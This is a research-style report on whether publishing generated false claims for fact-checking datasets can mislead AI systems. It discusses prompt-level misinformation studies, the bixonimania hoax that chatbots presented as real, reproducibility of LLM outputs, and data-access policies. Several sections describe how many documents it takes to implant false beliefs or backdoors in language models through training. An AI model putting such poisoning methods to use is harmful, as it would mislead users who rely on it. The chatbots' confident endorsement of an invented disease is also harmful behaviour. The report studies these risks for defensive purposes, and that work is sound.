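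In MINT, Becker and colleagues asked three LLMs questions with and without a passage of "extra information", and didn't tell the models that it might be false. A false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The losses were smallest on factual questions (0.12 to 0.16), which are the most like the claims in a fact-verification dataset, and larger on moral judgement (0.27 to 0.43).

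The effect came from false statements about the subject of the question. Becker and colleagues also tried irrelevant false passages, Wikipedia extracts on other subjects, and meaningless filler, and these changed accuracy by at most 0.06, with one exception. Passages written as conspiracy theories or hoaxes were about as misleading as the plain false statements, so flat prose like QACG's doesn't protect models from being misled.

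The published passages, which Llama-3.3 wrote, may understate the danger. When the other two LLMs wrote plain false statements for the same questions, nearly every model that read those statements lost more accuracy, and the largest loss rose to 0.55.

A model may also abandon a correct answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gave small LLMs outdated documents about questions they had already answered correctly on their own. The document overrode the correct answer in 30% to 66% of cases for a Llama model and in 36% to 76% for a Qwen model, with the highest rates when prompts included explicit instructions. Each set had only about 50 questions, and larger models might do better, but these documents were only out of date, not written to mislead a model.

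A one-sentence warning in the prompt can reduce the effect of false information. Becker and colleagues tested a warning that the extra information might be unreliable, using groups of three LLM agents that discussed a question before settling on an answer. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 0.18 if they voted and by up to 0.28 if they had to reach a consensus. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. The gains recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the false passage, and one of the three models tested did not improve significantly on the factual questions. Adding a fourth agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote didn't help, apparently because the others had already stated their answers.

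Models also abandon false claims from a prompt more easily than false claims from their training data. *Believe It or Not* compared the two and found that models often dropped a falsehood from the prompt when another LLM argued against it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models to accept whatever facts a special block in the prompt contains. The training made models stick to those facts more firmly, but they still abandoned them when challenged over several turns. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a web page may therefore drop it if the user argues, but users with no reason to doubt the claim are unlikely to do so.

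### Bixonimania, the disease that researchers made up

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a skin condition called bixonimania, which supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spent too long in front of a screen. Osmanovic Thunström taught students how companies build LLMs, and she wanted a clear example of how information gets into a model and comes out again. The team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post unreviewed work.

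They made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser," worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The papers' acknowledgments included colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, for the use of their laboratory, and the Sideshow Bob Foundation, for funding. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the methods section included the words "This entire paper is made up" and described the 50 participants as made up too.

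A reader who stopped at the abstract could have missed all this. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), the second of the two papers, opens by calling the condition "recently identified", then describes a randomised trial in which one group spent twelve hours a day under blue light for four weeks. The wavelengths it gives, 500 to 700 nanometres, run from green to red, but few readers would notice.

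Chatbots soon described the invented disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes several replies from April 2024 that Nature had reported. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some replies answered questions that named the disease, while others answered questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

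Chatbots did not readily name bixonimania unless the question already included the term. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light, but even then they listed other conditions first. So the false claim mostly reached users who asked about it by name or described a case that fitted it closely.

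People repeated the false claim too. In November 2024, the medical journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. The study cited one of the fake papers and mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition. According to Osmanovic Thunström, chatbots then treated the disease as better established because a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it. This is plausible, but it is her impression, not the result of a controlled comparison.

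Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal acted only after Nature contacted it. Its notice of 30 March 2026, headed *Retraction*, cites three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it. By then ChatGPT's answers had become less consistent. One answer to Nature described the condition as probably made up, but another a few days later described the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information.

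The dates suggest that at least the earliest replies came from live search. Copilot and Gemini were describing the disease in April 2024, within weeks of the first posts and before the second paper went up on 6 May. Companies usually take months to train and release a model, but a chatbot connected to a search engine could have found the blog posts on the day it answered. Osmanovic Thunström instead attributes the result mainly to training data, particularly Common Crawl. Later replies may have come from training, search, or both, and the public record doesn't show which.

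The disease was also well suited to a hoax because no honest source had ever used the word "bixonimania". A search for it could return only the team's own pages and, later, pages that relied on them. No article explained that the disease didn't exist, so chatbots had no correct account to draw on. By contrast, a search for Budapest's place in a well-known ranking would also bring up Wikipedia and Forbes.

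A few planted pages can also be enough on a non-medical subject. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* introduces an experiment in which Thomas Germain used common AI tools to gain an undeserved reputation as a hot dog eater. Few other pages were likely to contradict this claim either.

### Training a model on something false

False text does more lasting damage if a model learns from it. *Believe It or Not* describes the most thorough experiments on this, though their aim was to implant falsehoods as a tool for AI safety research. For each false fact, the researchers wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true. LLMs then turned the account into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, each about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages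 and trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the mixture.

The paper counts a model as believing a fact if it uses the fact in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. One of the falsehoods tested was that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked models about baking temperatures, but also asked them to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, a second LLM spent four turns pointing out contradictions.

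Plausible falsehoods generally persisted despite all of this. They included invented recent events, such as a golfer turning down a contract he had accepted, and technical claims that sound right to a non-expert, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. Giving models more time to reason made almost no difference. Larger models were at least as susceptible as smaller ones, so there is no reason to expect that increasing model size alone will solve the problem.

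Models held absurd falsehoods less firmly than plausible ones. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This difference is a concern for claim datasets, because a generator that swaps "7th" for "11th" produces a plausible falsehood that doesn't conflict with basic knowledge of the world.

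### How many documents it takes

Training looks much less dangerous given how much text it requires. The researchers repeated the experiment with 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents per fact. Belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and absurd claims needed more. For plausible facts, a smaller collection worked about as well if the model was trained on it several times.

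When the researchers replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single account, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but was much worse at applying the falsehood to related problems. Short, purely informative passages also worked less well than complete documents. A claim file consists of isolated sentences, so even if a model learned one, it might repeat the sentence without drawing any conclusions from it.

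Another kind of attack needs only a few hundred documents, rather than thousands per fact. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers hid malicious documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents gave the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, which in this case was producing useless output. The attack worked reliably at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 weren't enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

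The attack depended on the number of malicious documents, not their share of the data. If false beliefs worked the same way, the size of a training crawl would not protect a model from them. But a backdoor is easier to teach. The rest of the training data contains nothing about how to respond to an artificial trigger, whereas it may contain many correct statements about a real city or film. *Believe It or Not* cites earlier work suggesting that when training texts disagree, models tend to follow the more frequent claim or the source that looks more trustworthy. Either tendency would favour the truth about Budapest.

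Two blog posts and two papers are far fewer than 250 documents, let alone 2,000, which is another reason to doubt that training explains the first replies about bixonimania.

### Documents that announce they are false

Generated claims normally come with labels, and one might hope that a model would learn from both the label and the claim. *Believe It or Not* tested something close to this by putting a notice at the top of every training document, stating that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make LLMs believe something false. In a second version, the notice also identified which parts were untrue. A third version introduced each text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

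All three notices weakened the models' belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on their belief in the plausible ones. The models could understand the notices and, when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, easily recognised them as false. But they didn't seem to apply this ability while learning, or it didn't stop them from absorbing the false content. Attributing a claim to real institutions, invented ones or none at all also made no clear difference, which suggests that a false claim can do harm in training even without a respectable source.

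One method did prevent the model from believing a false account. The researchers trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the account was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully. They think it had learned the falsehood as part of a role, separate from what it would otherwise say. Unlike a warning about the text, the instruction changed what the model was practising.

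These experiments do not show that labels in a claim dataset are useless. The notices sat above about 500 tokens of consistent, detailed text asserting the falsehood. In a typical fact-verification dataset, the claim is one sentence with the label next to it, often with a passage of evidence that states the right answer. Training on the whole entry would expose a model to the correction at least as often as the error, but nobody seems to have tested this kind of training. The finding applies more directly to MINT and ContextConflict, whose false text runs to whole passages, and to any copy of a claim file that keeps only the claims.

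### One-line errors in a data file

QACG's file is very different from the training material in *Believe It or Not*. Its roughly 360,000 refuted claims, at ten to fifteen tokens each, would come to 4 or 5 million tokens. *Believe It or Not* used about that much text to implant a single falsehood, but QACG's file covers thousands of subjects, and each error probably appears only once or a few times.

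QACG's file also contradicts many of its false claims by including the true versions. For example, one sentence ranks Budapest 11th and another correctly ranks it 7th. False answers to the same question may also contradict each other. The documents in *Believe It or Not* worked best when they agreed with one another and stated the falsehood directly. A model trained on QACG's file might get slightly worse at recalling rankings, but it is hard to see how it would form a particular false belief about one.

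MINT is more concentrated, with nine passages per question, all written to support the same wrong answer. That is still hundreds of times fewer than the 2,000 documents at which the model began to believe a false claim. On present evidence, a published claim dataset is unlikely to give models false beliefs through training unless people copy it very widely. This evidence is indirect because the researchers trained a finished model on a concentrated set of false documents, rather than building a new model from trillions of tokens with a few false sentences mixed in.

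For each step in the chain, the evidence from generated claims is thinner than the evidence from other material:

| Step | Generated false claims or passages | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| A search agent retrieves the text from the web | Not yet shown | Copies of benchmarks (Han and colleagues), exam answers (Wang and colleagues) |
| A training crawl collects it and a developer keeps it | Not yet shown | Possible for bixonimania, but live search could explain the replies |
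| A model that reads it gives a wrong answer | Shown for MINT's passages (Becker and colleagues) | Outdated documents (*Stale-Document Poisoning*) |
| A model that trains on it treats it as fact | Not yet shown for a claim dataset | Thousands of purpose-written documents per fact (*Believe It or Not*) |
| A chatbot repeats it to users | Not yet shown | Bixonimania (Smithsonian magazine) |

The empty cells in the table mark effects that the studies described here didn't test for. FEVER's hand-written false claims have been public since 2018, and none of these studies reports an AI system repeating one, but none of them tested for it. Researchers could do so without much difficulty by taking a few hundred errors that appear only in a published file, asking current chatbots about those subjects with and without web search, and counting how often the chatbots repeat the errors.

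Such a test should include medicine, where the search route looks most dangerous. This route doesn't require thousands of documents; a handful was enough for bixonimania because there was nothing else to find. Few web pages compare one little-used drug with another, so a chatbot that searched for a comparison might find a generated claim and little to contradict it. Med-V1's claims are at least single, labelled sentences, but ContextConflict's false biomedical evidence would look much more like a real finding to a search agent that found it without its label.

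## Can others check the research without the generated claims?

When Pan and colleagues decided to withhold QACG's claims, they reasoned that others could "re-run the training pipeline" to repeat the experiments. Whether that is enough depends on what someone wants to check. They might want to:

- regenerate the original claims word for word
- get a similar result using new claims
- audit the original claims for errors, such as true statements labelled "refuted"

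Releasing only the code works best for checking whether new claims give a similar result, which is also the best test of whether a method works in general. Others can regenerate the original claims word for word only if the researchers controlled every source of randomness. The code is little help in an audit, because a new run produces new claims with their own errors.

### Rerunning QACG

Anyone who follows QACG's README generates the questions with T5 instead of the paper's BART model. Someone else trained this T5 model on the same reading-comprehension dataset, and neither the paper nor the README reports results for it. The choice could matter, since using an older question generator lowered F1 by almost 14 points. T5's results are probably much closer to BART's, because both models were first trained on large amounts of general text, and the older one was not.

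A rerun would produce different claims even with the original BART model, because the program picks wrong answers and extra sentences at random. Pan and colleagues also drew their 100,000 training claims of each type at random from the full set. The README's commands don't set a seed, the starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, although the code may set one internally. If the five candidates for each wrong answer are equally likely, a rerun would pick the original wrong answer about one time in five, even if every earlier step came out the same.

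The training instructions don't quite match the paper either. In the paper, the verifier trains on batches of 16 examples for five passes through the data. The README's command combines two batches of 16 before each update and stops after 20,000 updates. On a single GPU, that comes to 640,000 examples, or about two passes through the paper's 300,000 claims.

Software can also make a rerun's results differ. The README lists library versions from 2020 and early 2021, such as PyTorch 1.7.1, but no version for the Sense2Vec software that finds the wrong answers. A rerun also needs several downloads, including T5, Sense2Vec's phrase data and the model that turns answers into sentences. If one of them disappears, the code won't run as published.

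A rerun would still follow the same basic procedure and produce the same kinds of claims, and its scores should be close to the originals. Pan and colleagues report an F1 score of 77.1 in their main results and 76.1 in an appendix for what seems to be the same setup, so a rerun within a point or two would be good support for the method. A score of 70 would be hard to interpret, because the cause could be T5, the shorter training, a newer library or chance. Someone with the original claims could narrow this down by training the verifier on them. If it then scored 77, the generator would probably be the cause of the lower score.

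The code is more useful than the claims for answering some questions about the research. Pan and colleagues say they drew one wrong answer for each question, yet they report twice as many refuted claims as supported ones and don't explain the difference. A reader could probably find the reason in the code, but might not be able to work it out from the claims alone.

### Why an LLM may not write the same claim twice

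QACG makes random choices at a few steps, but an LLM usually makes one at every token. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. Users can turn off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the LLM always picks the most likely token. In theory, it then writes the same text every time.

In practice, running an LLM again on the same prompt often doesn't reproduce the same text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to rounding. A computer rounds the numbers it adds, so the total can depend slightly on the order of addition. That order can change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs, and how many prompts the LLM processes together. These tiny differences can change which token the LLM chooses when two are nearly tied. In one example, an LLM gave "know"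 a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the two runs had chosen different words, the rest of the text could differ too.

Yuan and colleagues tested four LLMs at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU number and batch size. When one LLM ran in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of its answers to a set of maths problems differed somewhere between setups. With the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, 2.2% differed, but FP32 needed twice as much memory and time.

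Different wording doesn't necessarily change the overall result. On the same maths problems, the standard deviation of that LLM's accuracy across the 12 setups was about 1 percentage point. It was 9 points on another test, but that test had just 30 questions, so each answer moved the score by more than 3 points.

Generated claims may be more stable than these answers because they are much shorter. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work that found more variation in longer outputs, and the LLM in their example could write thousands of tokens per answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes giving an LLM one prompt, first by itself and then in four kinds of batch, all at temperature zero. The output changed in only one of the batches, starting at the 58th token. A typical QACG claim would have ended long before that. Because the test used a single prompt, it shows that batching can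 change the text but not how often it does.

Even rare differences have many chances to occur when a project generates hundreds of thousands of claims. In MPCG, each round of rewriting builds on earlier ones, so a changed word in the first round could alter everything generated after it.

Researchers have less control when they use an LLM on a company's servers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the server may put the same request into a different batch each time, depending on what other users are sending. Setting a seed makes the random choice of tokens repeatable, but it doesn't prevent this variation in batching. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. The company offers a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice when something on the server has changed. Researchers can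 use the fingerprint to explain why a rerun failed, but not to restore the earlier system.

### When the LLM is no longer available

Companies also withdraw hosted LLMs altogether, sometimes very soon after researchers have used them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) took its measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026 and later checked whether the models it had named were still available. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen were gone, some since 16 June. One of the ten was a version of Gemma 3, whose weights Google has published, so a reviewer with suitable hardware could still run a copy. The study's outputs were also saved, so others can recheck its analysis even though they can't repeat the measurements.

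However, model retirement is not the main reason studies fail to replicate. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that studies using commercial LLMs mostly had the same problems as other research in the field. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to LLMs. Eight of the studies didn't name the model they used. Better reporting would fix that, but *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) points out that a reproducibility gap may remain even when a paper gives the exact model, version, access date and prompts.

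Several of the generators described earlier rely on models that their developers can withdraw. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their false claims, and once OpenAI stops offering that version, even people with the prompts won't be able to repeat the process exactly. MPCG is less affected because anyone can download the LLM that rewrites its claims, but it still uses GPT-4o-mini to extract the background.

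A researcher could use a different LLM, and MINT gives some idea of what would happen. Becker and colleagues had three LLMs write false statements about the same factual questions, and the table compares those statements. Two LLM judges decided whether each statement contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one.

| LLM that wrote the false statements | Share that passed both judges | Accuracy lost by the three LLMs that read them (scale of 0 to 1) |
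|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.1% | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS | 51.0% | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| GLM-4.7 | 80.7% | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The main finding held up, because false statements from every LLM reduced the accuracy of every reader. But the size of the effect varied, and for one reader it more than doubled. The share of statements that passed the judges varied even more, although GPT-OSS and GLM-4.7 were the judges and may have favoured their own statements. Researchers can therefore use a substitute LLM to test a general conclusion, but they can't count on matching a particular number.

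### Seeds, archived weights and checksums

Authors who want to withhold their claims but let others regenerate them exactly need an LLM with downloadable weights. They could then:

1. Archive the weights, the code, the source texts and the exact software versions.
2. Record the prompts, the seed and other settings, the hardware and the batch size.
3. Use software that gives the same output whatever else is in the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes systems that achieve this with specially written GPU routines.
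4. Publish a checksum of the finished file.

A checksum is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file changes the checksum, and with a modern method it is practically impossible to find a different file with the same checksum. If a researcher's rerun produces a file with the published checksum, the researcher knows that the file is identical to the unreleased original. If the authors later share the original with an auditor, the auditor can also use the checksum to confirm that nobody has altered the file since the checksum was published.

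This method shows only whether the files match exactly, so a rerun that differs by one comma fails just as a rerun with entirely different claims would. Authors could publish a separate checksum for each claim, which would show how many matched. People could then check whether a false claim they had guessed was in the file, but they would gain little because they would already have the claim.

Exact reruns are also difficult. Yuan and colleagues note that fixed seeds and the usual software settings don't always make results repeatable. Their method stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Even with this method, up to 3.4% of outputs differed between setups. At that rate, a file of 10,000 claims would almost certainly fail the checksum test, though short claims might differ less often. The method can't work if the generator depends on a hosted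 LLM that nobody outside the company can archive.

For MINT, Becker and colleagues give the exact revision of each LLM and the version of the software that ran it. But they generated the passages in BF16 at a temperature of 0.7, and the generation settings in their paper don't include a seed, so a rerun would probably produce similar passages with different wording. That matters little for MINT because the original passages are public, but it would matter for a project that documented its text equally well and withheld it.

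If exact regeneration works, it also undermines part of the case for withholding the claims, because anyone with the right hardware can recreate the whole file, including the labels. A matching checksum shows only that the code produces those claims, not whether the "refuted" ones are false.

### What only the text reveals

A person or an LLM has to read the claims to find out whether they are false. In MINT, only 26.9% of the passages on factual questions and 37.3% of those on moral questions passed both judges. For the common-sense questions, whose scenarios are fictional, Becker and colleagues mainly checked whether a plain false statement supported the wrong answer, and 47.9% did.

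The low pass rates are partly due to the judges. GPT-OSS passed 57.5% of the factual passages, while GLM-4.7 passed only 30.3%. GLM-4.7 also gave unreadable replies for 8% to 14% of passages, depending on the type of question, and the overall figures count these as failures. Leaving out the unreadable replies raises the pass rate for factual passages from 26.9% to about 29%. Someone with only the code could rerun both judges on new passages but couldn't tell which judge was right about the original ones.

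Reading one example takes seconds and reveals a problem that a summary of pass rates doesn't show. One question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855, and the answer is Cambodia. The plain "false fact" is that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, which confuses travellers about the codes. That may be untrue, but it doesn't assign 855 to the wrong country. One of the rewrites even includes the correct statement that another neighbour of Vietnam "actually uses the 855 code".

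Becker and colleagues also had people check 385 passages. Three annotators judged whether each one kept the false fact it was based on. By majority vote, 75.8% did. This measures how faithfully the LLM rewrote its own starting statement, but even a perfectly faithful passage might not contradict the right answer. All three annotators agreed on only 56.4% of passages, and their agreement score was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

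Running the code can't reproduce these human judgements. A second group of annotators might well reach a different figure, but they would need to rate the same passages. If only the code were released, they would have to rate new text, and a different figure might then reflect either the text or the raters. Outsiders would also need the original text to recheck the 30 graduates' ratings of MPCG's claims and the 2 accidental truths that Pan and colleagues found in a sample of 100.

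With a random sample of 1,000 refuted claims, an auditor could estimate an error rate of around 2% to within about one percentage point, so an audit doesn't necessarily require the whole file. A sample that size would be much more informative than the original 100 and would make far fewer false claims public than releasing the file. But it wouldn't help someone find and remove all the errors before training a model.

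### What publication venues require

Conferences influence which of these checks are possible, and their rules differ widely. QACG appeared at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Authors who submit to ACL conferences through ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system, now complete a responsible-research checklist. It covers risks such as disinformation, the intended use of new data, software versions, whether results come from one run or several, and the instructions given to annotators. No item requires authors to release data or code. Authors may answer "No" to a question if they explain why, and a "No" alone is not grounds for rejection.

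The checklist therefore works mainly through disclosure. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers at EMNLP and later ACL conferences would include the completed checklist. Readers can see what authors said about the risks, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Releasing only the code and publishing everything both fit these rules easily.

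NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a more detailed checklist for papers in general. The conference asks authors for enough information to reproduce the main results and for open access to data and code, but accepts "No" on access unless the code is central to the contribution. Under a separate question on safeguards, authors who release data or models with a high risk of misuse should take precautions, such as usage guidelines or restrictions on access. The conference recognises that this is difficult and asks for a "best faith effort".

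The 2026 checklist can require little in practice. In the one at the end of *Latent Causal Void*, a paper on detecting misinformation, Li, Jian and colleagues (2026) answered "No" on reproducibility, on open data and code, and on discussing the paper's effects on society, though they acknowledged that the subject "clearly has societal relevance". They marked the safeguards question as not applicable because they weren't releasing a high-risk model or dataset. Withholding the data removed the need for safeguards but made the work harder to check.

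### Where openness and misuse rules conflict

The rules are much stricter in NeurIPS's Evaluations and Datasets track, where a dataset of generated claims would be a natural submission. NeurIPS (2026) applies the same hosting rules to synthetic datasets as to others. Authors must make their data public by the time they submit the final version of an accepted paper, and the conference may remove the paper from its proceedings if they don't. They can keep a separate test set private to stop LLMs from training on it, but the public part has to be the main contribution.

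The track allows restricted access only as an exception. The restriction must serve the public good, as with sensitive medical data, and access must follow an established procedure that is fast, open to a large section of the public, and likely to last for many years. Misusing this exception is grounds for rejection. Guo and colleagues plan to judge each request themselves, so they would struggle to meet these conditions. They might persuade the organisers that withholding political falsehoods serves the public good, but they would still need an established procedure.

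The track takes misuse into account mainly by requiring documentation. NeurIPS has authors describe the risks of misuse, the steps they have taken against them, and any uses they advise against. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, warn that reviewers will see a flag on any dataset submission that lacks this information. The same documentation should record the seeds, prompts or generator used to produce synthetic data, which helps both researchers who want to regenerate the claims and anyone who wants to generate more.

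The strictest rule on code applies to data generators, the part of this research most useful for deliberate misuse. NeurIPS requires authors whose main contribution is a data generator to release the code at submission, because reviewers can't otherwise test what it does. Authors whose contribution is a codebase rather than a fixed dataset don't have to host a dataset. A team that presented its work as a claim generator might therefore be able to publish the generator and withhold the claims, as Pan and colleagues originally promised. If the team presented the same work as a dataset, it would have to publish the claims, which would let others audit them but also expose them to crawlers.

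## Do labels, access requests and other partial measures work?

Research groups have options between publishing everything and publishing only the code. They can label the claims, make them less realistic, lock them in an archive, or require people to apply for access. Researchers developed most of these measures to protect privacy or to keep test questions out of training data, so most of the evidence about them comes from those uses.

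### Access on request

Projects that restrict access to their false text usually tell people to email the researchers for it. This should deter casual misusers, and it keeps the text off the open web. How much it hinders honest researchers depends on how many of them get a reply.

Most partial measures don't work. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak requested the data behind 1,792 open-access journal articles whose data statements offered to share it. 254 researchers replied, and 122, or 6.8% of the total, sent the data.

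Research on detecting lies in text is the closest field to this one, and its record on sharing data is no better. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, found 46 of the field's 134 datasets online and emailed 82 researchers about the other 88. Eleven replied, and three of them supplied their data. Of the other eight, four no longer had the data, three weren't allowed to share it, and one sent a broken link. Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner (2025), in *Four Shades of Life Sciences*, report that many existing datasets of health and science misinformation are poorly curated or inaccessible.

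Computational linguists, who build many of the fact-verification systems, have done better. Wieling, Rawee and van Noord (2018), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, asked for the missing data behind papers from the 2011 and 2016 ACL meetings and got it about a third of the time. The rate was nearly the same for both years, so the age of the papers doesn't explain the failures. They thought their rate was probably an upper limit because a former ACL president had signed the emails. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reports the best rate, with researchers obtaining 18 of 35 datasets that papers had offered on request.

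Some reported rates of data sharing look better than they are. *Data sharing statements* (Archer, Barks and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of the medical researchers who had offered data on request "ultimately provided access". This figure measures willingness to share, not how often they provided the data, because the study's emails only asked whether they were willing and did not require them to send anything.

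Even a successful request can take weeks. In *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, 22 of 118 researchers supplied some or all of the data, after 37 days on average. Guo and colleagues also plan to handle requests for code individually. Such requests succeed about as often as requests for data do in the studies with better results. In *Care to share?*, Krähmer, Schächtele and Schneck (2023) received code from 37.5% of the social scientists they reached, after sending up to three reminders.

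A team that deliberately restricts access to its claims may answer requests more reliably than these researchers did, at least in the first year. But many requests failed because researchers didn't reply, had lost the files or had changed jobs, and a careful ethics statement doesn't prevent any of those problems.

Responses to access requests are also unfair. In *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent 16,000 requests for datasets while posing as fictional PhD students. The student's apparent race affected the response rate, and their university affected access to the data. In a separate survey, 15% of researchers in the Global South who had requested data said they got it more than half the time, compared with 34% in the Global North.

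Someone vetting an emailed access request sees a name, an institution and a stated purpose. The name and institution are weak evidence of whether the sender will spread falsehoods, and anyone can make up a purpose. So a request system probably turns away many more honest researchers than propagandists, although nobody has measured how many propagandists apply.

### Registration and terms of use

Registration lets researchers get a dataset without emailing the owner, who may not reply. A site such as Hugging Face can "gate" a dataset, so that users must sign in and accept conditions before they download it. If approval is automatic, this takes a researcher a minute or two. Gating also keeps out ordinary crawlers, which don't fill in forms, and gives the owner a list of who downloaded the dataset. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* includes 24 datasets that required only a login.

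Requiring people to request access protects a dataset only until the first download. Han and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a gated dataset can upload it again without the gate, on purpose or by accident. This happened to Humanity's Last Exam. Search agents found its answers in ungated copies posted by other users, despite the access conditions on the official version.

Copies are also hard to trace. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages dated before the test's release, their scores fell, which suggests that later pages, such as copies and commentary, had been helping. The filter relied on the dates listed on pages, so it may have missed some later pages. Research on leaks can also cause more leaks. Han and colleagues warn that published search logs can spread test answers, but they released their own complete logs so that others could audit the work.

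Terms of use give the owner grounds to ask a host to remove a copy, which helps if the owner finds the copy and the host cooperates. They don't stop someone who already intends to deceive people, since that person will agree to the terms anyway.

### Where to put the label

A project can mark its claims as false in a separate column, in a warning on the dataset's page, or inside the text of each claim. These labels differ mostly in whether they stay with the claims when somebody copies the data.

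A warning on the original page is the easiest to lose, because it stays there when the file is copied elsewhere. A label column stays with the file, but it disappears when someone extracts the sentences or a search tool shows a single line. Only a refutation inside the sentence is likely to stay with it. For example, "Budapest ranks 11th" could become "Forbes ranked Budapest 7th, not 11th". But a verifier trained on such sentences would learn to look for "not" instead of comparing the claim with the evidence. Researchers could add the refutation in a standard form and supply a script that removes it before training. A propagandist could run the same script, so this measure helps only when people would otherwise spread the false claims by accident.

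An AI system can still get the answer wrong when a correction appears next to a false statement. Yang and colleagues gave LLMs true evidence alongside misinformation and asked for the correct conclusion. GPT-5 reached it in 61.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.6%. Those are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Yang and colleagues also found that when the LLMs summarised conflicting texts, they favoured whichever evidence came first. That test didn't involve misinformation, but the result is a reason to put the refutation before the false claim.

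An explicit warning can also make an AI model carry out fewer genuine requests. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues found that a simple forewarning made four of five models less likely to act on false notices. With the warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on 7% of false notices, down from 29%, but it also carried out only 48% of genuine requests, down from 89%. If a model trains on the text instead of reading it in a prompt, labels marking the text as false do little to stop the model from learning plausible claims as true.

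The experiments with a misleading AI-written article suggest that a specific correction works better for human readers than a general warning about AI. Participants read the whole article before seeing the correction. A one-line claim with its refutation attached may work differently, especially if readers later remember the claim and forget the refutation.

Labels can also be wrong. In another part of *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan and colleagues had LLMs write thousands of "misleading narratives" and kept the ones that another LLM rated as credible and worth sharing. Two people checked 150 of these and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. If the team had published the collection under a blanket warning, they would have told readers to disbelieve a lot of accurate information about health, elections and public services.

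### Encrypted archives, marker strings and crawler rules

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence against crawlers that takes very little effort. The researcher puts the data in a password-protected archive, such as a zip file, and publishes the password beside it. Anyone can open the file, but a crawler that collects text gets only scrambled characters. A licence that forbids distributing altered versions is meant to stop people from reposting the contents unencrypted.

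Ordinary compression doesn't reliably hide text from crawlers, because some unpack files automatically. Dataset sites also have to turn off the online preview, which would otherwise display the hidden text. Jacovi and colleagues suggest showing a few examples instead and treating those as already leaked.

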